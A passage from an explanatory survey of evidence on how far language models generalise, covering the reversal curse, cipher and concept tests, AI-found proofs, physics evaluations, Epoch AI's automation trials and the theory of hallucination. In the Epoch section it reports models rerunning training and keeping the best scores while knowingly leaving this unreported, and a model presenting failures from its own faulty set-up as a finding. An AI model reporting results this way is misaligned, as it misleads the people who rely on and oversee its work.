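Researchers can also test what carries over by leaving out facts that the rest of the training data imply. Detkov and Thomson (2026) did this in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, using invented worlds of 1,024 numbered places and a few actions that lead from one place to another. The numbers are only names, so a network can't use them to guess that 2 is close to 1. In one kind of world, the action R always undoes the action L, so "from 2, L leads to 1" implies "from 1, R leads to 2". They left out 10% of the facts about one action, all of which followed from the remaining facts in this way.

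They trained networks on the same short paths, such as "place 5, L, place 9, R, place 5", in two ways. In next-state training, the input shows that L led to place 9 before the network predicts where R leads. In compositional training, the network predicts the same places, but its input leaves out place 9, so it has to compute the combined effect of L and R.

Both methods taught the networks the facts in the training data. On the missing facts, next-state training gave under 1% accuracy, no better than guessing, while compositional training averaged 96%. The average covers worlds where one action undoes another, worlds where the order of two actions doesn't matter, and worlds where one action has the same effect as two others in a row. The result held for transformers and three other kinds of network. Next-state training did no better with a transformer 17 times larger or with longer training.

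A simplified linear network shows why hiding the middle place matters. Suppose the network represents each place s by a vector xₛ and each action by a matrix M, and turns the result into a prediction with a final matrix U. Next-state training requires U M_L x₂ to give the answer "1", but it doesn't require M_L x₂ to equal x₁, the vector the network uses when a path starts from place 1. The network can therefore represent "arriving at 1" and "starting from 1" in unrelated ways, and what it learns about one need not help with the other.

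If the network never sees the middle place, it has to apply M_R directly to M_L x₂, and the prediction has to match the one it makes when it starts from place 1. This pushes training towards a single vector for each place:

M_L x₂ = x₁

The same then holds for every fact in the training data. Each path that goes out by L and back by R gives M_R M_L x = x for the place where it started. With hundreds of such places and only 32 numbers in each vector, these equations are normally enough to make M_R M_L the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The missing fact follows:

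M_R x₁ = M_R M_L x₂ = x₂

Detkov and Thomson trained linear networks of this kind and found that the networks came much closer to satisfying these equations after compositional training. They also trained larger networks on views from scanned homes, where stepping left undoes stepping right. Compositional training did better there too, scoring 66% on the missing facts compared with 13%.

Even the successful networks didn't follow implications very far. Some missing facts follow only from other missing facts, so deriving them takes two or more steps. In worlds where the order of actions doesn't matter, networks trained on paths of two actions got 95% of one-step facts right, 49% of two-step facts, 15% of three-step facts and 5% of four-step facts. Training on paths of three actions raised accuracy on two-step facts by 43 percentage points. The networks also never learned a rule such as "doing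 A three times brings you back to the start" in worlds built around that rule, even with ten times as much training.

Detkov and Thomson found a similar contrast in language models with 4 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on invented biographies that gave family relations in one of two styles. In the first, a woman's "mother was Sophie Lane, whose father was Andrew Ling"; in the second, her "mother's father was Andrew Ling". They then asked the models to name maternal grandparents that the biographies had never labelled as such. Models trained on the first style got almost none right, while those trained on the second averaged 81%.

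The 81% is less impressive than it sounds, because the second style nearly states the answer and the model only has to connect "mother's father" with "maternal grandfather". When the researchers removed the equivalent paths from the invented worlds, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%. The near-zero score for the first style is more striking, since those biographies also named the grandfather, in the same sentence as the mother.

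### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known failure of this kind in language models. When asked to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 succeeded 79% of the time. When given the parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

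The researchers couldn't see GPT-4's training data, so they also fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order. After training with the description first, the largest model gave the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions, but the right description for only 0.1% of the names. After training with the name first, it never produced the right name from a description, and it assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name. Using larger models, adding more data or including other facts in both orders made no difference.

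GPT-4 can easily name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son if the prompt states that she is Tom Cruise's mother, so the failure doesn't come from misunderstanding "mother" and "son." *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reached the same conclusion from controlled experiments, in which models trained on facts in both orders did about equally well in both directions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the test also requires the reversed statement to follow from the original. "Every dog is an animal" doesn't imply that every animal is a dog, so a model is correct not to reverse it.

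The likely cause is the direction of next-token prediction. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes the model more likely to produce her name after his, but doesn't train it to produce his name after hers. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that when a simplified one-layer transformer is trained on facts in one direction, all the candidate answers remain equally likely in the other. When they added training sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about how people are related, a model with a billion weights went from almost no correct reversals to 50%. The curse is therefore not a fixed limit of left-to-right models.

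Other remedies may fix the answers without producing the understanding we might expect. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model fill them in. A 4-billion-weight model trained this way got 45% of the reversed facts about invented celebrities right. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy on reversed new facts was still close to 0%. Accuracy also fell to 0% when the name was never hidden during training, so the model could give names only if it had practised producing them. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were about as far apart as those of unrelated facts, or of facts that shared only a subject. The paper concluded that the models had probably stored two separate entries.

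The effect is much smaller when today's large models are asked about well-documented facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could complete each fact in its original context, then asked about it in both directions. When GPT-5 answered without reasoning first, it recalled 82.9% of these facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With reasoning, the gap shrank from nine percentage points to two.

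Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. They infer that the models have learned the link in both directions but fail to recall it. However, a model could recognise the right answer without having stored the reverse fact. If Tom Cruise is one of the options, it can check who his mother is, which is the direction it learned. Reasoning might help for the same reason, since the model can think of candidates and check each one.

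The nine-point gap also doesn't show how GPT-5 would handle a fact that appeared in its training data in only one order, because large training collections often state well-known facts both ways. The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence about that case. A model fine-tuned on a company's records may therefore be unable to answer questions that reverse the order of the training examples, unless those examples cover both orders or the model can look up the records.

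### Physical laws in generated video

Video generators still often break physical laws. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight generators on 40 tasks with measurable answers. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should reach a height equal to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels before landing. The best generator scored 57.76 out of 100, which includes some credit for visual consistency. An overall score can hide which laws a generator gets wrong, so *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) scores 13 laws separately.

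More focused training can teach a generator a physical law that nobody programmed into it. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six generators on simulated videos of ceiling lamps swinging during earthquakes, training them only to match the videos. All six learned that a lamp swings most when the shaking matches its natural frequency. Five also learned that wider swings take longer, although the effects behind this made up less than 1% of the motion in the training videos. Those five reproduced the slower swing after seeing two seconds of real motion. Only one of them did so from a single still picture of a lamp pulled to one side, and it succeeded in three of four attempts. Like the taxi network, the other four had learned how things move but could not always infer the starting situation.

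## What large language models get right and wrong

Most evidence about large language models comes from their answers. If the interpolation view is right, a model's accuracy should depend on how common a problem is in the training data, and researchers can use the answers to test this.

### Likely and unlikely answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* by reasoning about models as biologists reason about animals. ("Autoregression" here means next-token prediction.) Knowing which problem an animal evolved to solve helps to predict its strengths and weaknesses. For example, Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds each year, and they do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds. Language models are trained to predict text from the internet, so the researchers expected them to do better on common tasks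 than on rare ones, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer, so the answer's likelihood shouldn't matter. In a shift cipher, for example, every letter moves the same number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it wasn't.

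The rarity of the task mattered too. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12, although it is no easier to undo. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence shifted by 13 places as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but when the same sentence was shifted by 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

That wrong answer isn't a pure invention. It has the right number of words, its first four words have the right number of letters, and the fourth word is correct. GPT-4 seems to have combined a partial decoding with a guess about what people usually write. Bayes' rule gives the odds between two readings of a message, A and B, when a decoder does this:

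P(A | message) / P(B | message) = [P(message | A) / P(message | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

Suppose A is correct, and an uncertain decoding favours it by 20 to 1, but B is 100 times more common as a piece of text. The odds are then 5 to 1 in favour of B. If the decoding favoured A by a million to one, the odds would be 10,000 to 1 in favour of A, despite its rarity.

These results are better evidence that GPT-4 had an unreliable procedure for the cipher, and filled the gaps with likely text, than that it had no procedure. A model without one would almost never decode an unlikely string of words, but GPT-4 decoded 13% of such strings. People fill gaps in a similar way when they read bad handwriting. A person who understood the cipher, though, could check the result, and would notice that "prepared" has eight letters while the coded word has seven.

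In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1. Its accuracy on the shift cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks, but a gap reappeared when the researchers made some tasks harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was worse at sorting them into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order.

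The model also used far more tokens to make acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although its accuracy was nearly the same (99.9% and 100%). This is roughly what Bayes' rule predicts if reasoning makes the procedure more reliable, because likelihood would then matter less, except where the procedure is still unreliable.

The newest model in these two studies is o1-preview, which is now very old. McCoy and colleagues suggested letting models run code, and today's agents routinely run it. A short program undoes a shift of 12 as reliably as a shift of 13, so an agent that writes one avoids the problem on ciphers. It may still face the problem on tasks that no short program can solve.

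### Defining a concept and using it

A model may also state a rule correctly and then fail to follow it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) first explains why exams work for people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few questions are enough to reveal it.

In their framework, an interpretation f of a concept gives each possible example x a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't, and f* is the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S that only a person with the correct interpretation could get entirely right:

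if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept if it answers a set of test questions about it correctly but gets other cases wrong. The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were fake façades. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, we can't infer from a model's high exam score what we would infer from a person's.

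The researchers treated a correct definition as the key sign that a model understood a concept. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then tested whether the models could recognise examples of the concepts they had defined, produce new examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

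The published failure rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is on a different scale from the other two. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives 50% wrong answers, so the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would match random guessing. A rate of 0.55 therefore means about 28% of the answers were wrong.

| Model | Classification: published rate | Classification: share wrong | Generation: share wrong | Editing: share wrong |
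|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | about 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | about 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 0.55 | about 28% | 40% | 40% |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme. A person with a mistaken idea of rhyme would also have got the explanation or the final judgement wrong. This fits the view that a model has several mechanisms for the same task, which don't always give consistent results.

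The argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also apply it, which seems too strong. Plenty of students can recite the definition of the sunk cost fallacy and still miss an example of it. Some of the test cases were also hard to judge, such as posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Mancoridis and colleagues had behavioural scientists label these, but a careful reader might disagree with some of the labels. Rhymes are a difficult test for a different reason, since a model receives tokens and not sounds, although researchers using circuit tracing found that a Claude model of the same generation chose a rhyme in advance.

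Still, the definition is the part of a concept that a model is most likely to have seen word for word, so stating it correctly is poor evidence that the model can use the concept. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models, but the warning about exams applies to any model whose mistakes differ from the ones people make.

### Altered problems and puzzles

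If a model may have memorised a test, researchers can write a new one or change the old one. Keller and Eisenmann describe how possible memorisation affected claims about GPT-4's grasp of other people's beliefs. GPT-4 did as well as people on published tests, which its training data probably included. On new tests, it scored above chance but about ten percentage points below people. In another study, it solved about as many newly written false-belief problems as six-year-olds do. Memorisation may have inflated its scores, but it couldn't account for all of its success.

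For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), the best-known altered test in mathematics, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in school problems and sometimes added an irrelevant detail. One problem mentioned that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total. Such details cut accuracy by up to 65%, though the largest fall was in a small model and o1-preview's accuracy fell far less. Children make similar mistakes, because every number in a school problem usually matters. Leading models have since moved well beyond school problems, and Keller and Eisenmann note that AI reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

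In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. Accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the models had hit limits on answer length, that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models could write a program to solve a large Tower of Hanoi.

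This reply addresses the failures on long puzzles well, but it doesn't address another result from the original paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong within about five moves in a river-crossing puzzle. Length can't explain such an early failure. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and the researchers suspected that the larger river-crossing puzzles were rare in training data, though the two puzzles may also differ in difficulty.

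### Proofs that nobody had written

The strongest evidence against the claim that models only recombine familiar text comes from problems that nobody had solved. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, report that AI agents have solved several important open problems in mathematics, sometimes after a prompt from someone with no formal mathematical expertise. The most famous is the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It concerns the equations for the flow of a fluid such as water:

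∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f,  with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and f any outside force. The question was whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, about a century of work for one agent running continuously. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof for the case with no outside force, along with a computer-checkable version, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity…* (2026).

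These proofs show that a model can do more than repeat or reword its training data, because that data can't have contained a proof that nobody had found. Luck can't explain them either. If a proof required 100 choices with ten plausible options each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, far too many for any number of agents to try. The agents must have been much better than chance at picking promising steps.

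The proofs are consistent with the claim that models build new results out of known techniques. But mathematicians do this too, so anyone who uses the claim to argue that models don't understand has to explain which combinations require understanding. It is also unclear how much of the central idea in OpenAI's proof came from its agents. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even by Buckmaster's account, the agents had to turn the method into a complete proof, which takes much more than rewording.

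If understanding means an ability, a proof is excellent evidence that at least the system of agents as a whole understands, but it doesn't show what representations produced the proof.

### Fifty physics calculations

Chandra and colleagues tested a wider range of abilities with 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems, often adapting a calculation from one of their own papers so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields much longer.

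GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access, at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra was right in each case. Without web access, it solved 46. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from published papers, so Astra must have learned large parts of the literature during training.

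The other agents' errors are more informative about interpolation. One problem asks for a quantity in a model of a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, and a published paper gives the equations for five dimensions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made a similar mistake on another problem, where it replaced the specified initial data with data from a related paper. It didn't make this mistake without web access.

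In 2026, some models therefore still make errors because they favour the familiar case, now on problems far harder than shift ciphers. But Astra solved both of these problems, so next-token prediction doesn't make this bias unavoidable.

Every agent failed on the same problem, which gave them a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it. The network trained on planetary orbits also failed to work backwards from data to a law. However, one problem is weak evidence of a general weakness, and Chandra and colleagues say its solution involved some play on the terms in the question.

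The researchers describe the collection as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a known technique extends a known result, so a near-perfect score is compatible with a strong form of the view that models recombine what they know. The score is hard to reconcile with the idea that models do this without regard to whether the pieces fit, since most of the calculations would then be wrong. The researchers ran each agent only once per condition. They also can't rule out that some answers had leaked, because some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems.

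Agents had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October 2026. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because a clear calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a question worth asking. In their experience, which they admit they can't quantify, agents are bad at choosing such questions and at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard.

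### Work without an answer key

The research group Epoch AI has tested some of these other skills on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria the researchers would apply to an employee's work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement.

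One of Astra's mistakes was to set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs in an experiment couldn't return an answer, and then present these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Astra could surely have explained why a faulty set-up makes a result meaningless, so this looks like a much newer model showing the gap between defining a concept and using it.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models the following month, and none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

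This is a demanding standard, and a score of 82% can represent a lot of useful work. The range of tasks that models can do is also growing. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on entire freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026).

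Epoch has also tested whether models can invent a new way to train language models. In the experiment, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after the researchers adjusted for how much it slowed training. The gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

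Fable 5 and Sol both reran nearly identical training runs and picked the best scores. If luck alone gives each run's score a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The models' reasoning shows they recognised that picking the best scores would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them.

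Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training but still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. The models had trouble carrying out a known idea, so a lack of original ideas can't be the whole problem.

This experiment covers a single invention, and other evidence on originality is mixed. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found no fundamentally new method in its tests of research agents, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones. But the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, in which Fable introduced new ideas while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small adjustments, such as shortening the training schedule.

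### Familiar, checkable or something else

Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the unevenness of the strongest models of 2026 "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". One explanation is that models do well on what is familiar, and another is that they do well when a computer can check the answer.

| Task | Is the method familiar? | Can a computer check the result? | Best result |
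|---|---|---|---|
| Shift cipher with unlikely answers (2024) | Yes | Yes | 47% correct |
| Physics calculations (2026) | Mostly | Yes | 49 of 50 |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (2026) | Partly | Yes | Proved |
| A new training method (2026) | No | Yes, but slowly and with noise | 15% of the human gain |
| Epoch's own work (November 2026) | Mostly | Often not | 82% of the standard on average |

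Familiarity explains much of the older evidence, including the ciphers, the definitions and the river crossings. It also fits the physics errors in which agents kept using a published formula that no longer applied. But it does not explain the best and worst of the 2026 results well. Nobody had proved the Navier–Stokes result before, yet models did poorly on charts and research plans, which are common on the web. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic even after Epoch gave it many examples of Epoch's style.

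Checkability explains the recent results better, probably because post-training rewards correct answers to checkable problems and an agent can test its own attempts while it works. Feedback seems to help when it is exact and takes little compute. A proof checker gives the same verdict every time, while a training run takes a lot of compute and its score depends partly on luck. This may be why the models failed the test of new training methods even though it had a measurable score.

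Agents may also have trouble learning from their own attempts during a long task. Epoch AI had models play a complex board game repeatedly to see whether they improved, and *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that they learned from experience. A game gives plenty of feedback, so checkability wouldn't explain this result. Such a weakness would matter more in a research project than in a calculation that takes an expert a day, and it would fit the models' reliance on their first attempts in Epoch's November test.

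The pattern also differs between developers. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch's index for mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Both models use next-token prediction, so it can't by itself explain why their strengths differ. Differences in post-training are a plausible cause, but the companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to check.

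This is close to what McCoy and colleagues would expect. In 2023 they predicted a model's strengths from the pressures that shaped it, and they treated next-word prediction as the main one. For a 2026 model, the same method has to include rewards for correct proofs and working code. It would then predict strong results where developers can score answers automatically, with some remaining bias towards familiar text. Researchers could separate the two influences by giving agents common and rare versions of the same calculation and letting them check their answers in only half of the attempts.

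## What prediction implies for reliability

Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds, so a model can have a high average score and still be unreliable. There are two well-known arguments that next-token prediction itself causes unreliability. The first is that a good predictor of text will sometimes state falsehoods, and the second is that its mistakes must accumulate over a long task.

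### Why a good predictor makes things up

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model produces. In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

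Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that pretraining would cause errors like this even if every statement in the training text were true. Anyone can use a language model to judge whether statements are true, by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability and rejecting the rest. If those judgments are often wrong, they argue, the model must also generate many falsehoods.

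To make this precise, they divide plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Half of the statements in the judge's test come from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share the judge gets wrong − |V|/|E| − δ

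The 2 appears because errors make up only half of the judge's test. Each error has a 1/(2|E|) chance of appearing in the test, but if the judge wrongly accepts it, the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as large. The term |V|/|E| is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.

The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. δ is the difference between how often the model generates statements that the judge would accept and how often those statements occur in real text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the two frequencies differed, scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down would lower the loss.

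Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the judge accepts only dates with a probability above 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the right one. Valid statements make up half of the judge's test, so its error rate is 0.5 and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

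A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. Such a model puts all its probability on a reply that is rare in real text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound falls to about zero. The theorem therefore shows that any model that closely matches how people write must make these errors, not that every language model must.

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors needn't be about the people whose birthdays appeared once. The share of facts seen once is used to estimate how much remains unseen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If you catch 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species you've caught only once, the next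 butterfly has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species.

The full result subtracts some corrections:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of facts that appear once and N is the number of training examples. If s is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed minimum for birthdays is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million.

The theorem also assumes that the training data contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask about each person as often as the training data mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when such assumptions fail. That seems right for the first two, but users who mostly ask about famous people would see fewer errors.

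### Which errors understanding could prevent

A model cannot work out an unlisted birthday however well it understands dates and people, so inventing one is not evidence that it lacks that understanding. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved an earlier version of the theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that recur in its training data or that follow from a rule, such as 572 < 120,523, so errors about these facts must have another cause.

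Sometimes a model makes mistakes because it represents the subject badly. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Models of this kind receive the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly.

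Invented references are harder to explain, since most publications appear in many places online. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that a neural network simply stores titles less reliably than a database does (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their argument published in *Nature* in 2026).

Someone asked for a stranger's birthday would normally say they don't know it. Models often have some of the information needed to do the same. Kalai and Vempala cite studies that detected hallucinations from a model's internal activations, its token probabilities or its answers to further questions. So part of the problem is that models answer despite signs of their own uncertainty.

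The theorem covers any system fitted to the distribution of real text, so producing one token at a time is not the cause, at least statistically. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also speak one word at a time.

### Why models keep guessing

Post-training can teach a model to decline to answer or to say that it doesn't know. Yet in November 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each invented a different meaning for "PGGB", which stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain.

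Kalai and colleagues argue that the way people grade models encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025 gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up favouring models that guess.

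On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini almost always answered and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

The researchers propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect to score

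p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, an error costs three points, and answering pays only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

The *Nature* paper reports a test of how grading affects a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table shows the results on SimpleQA when the questions didn't mention any penalty. The shares of wrong answers are derived from the published scores.

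| Model | Right, without the safeguard | Right, with it | Wrong, without the safeguard | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. When the questions included the penalty for errors, versions of the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty level.

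But stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough. When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. This is evidence that they misjudge their chances of being right, as well as responding to the wrong incentives.

Web search helps with published facts. But ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing, and finding documents doesn't prevent every miscalculation. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. For example, a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else, though it would be much less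 useful than a language model.

### Current hallucination rates

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall that counts abstentions separately from errors. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to give a correct answer. Its hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model got right:

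hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% of questions answered correctly. A June blog post, *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), gave GPT-5.5's hallucination rate as 86%, compared with 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 28% for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. GPT-5.5's two figures imply that it answered roughly 37% of all the questions incorrectly.

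Models have improved a good deal since then. On a harder version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 now has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 was wrong on about 12% of the questions, which is still more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

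Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. But a low rate shows only that a model abstains when it can't answer correctly, and it may be able to answer very few questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next-lowest rate, at 8%.

All of these models learned to predict text, yet their hallucination rates differ by more than a factor of ten. This suggests that hallucination in an assistant depends heavily on what developers do after pretraining.

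### Do mistakes accumulate over long tasks?

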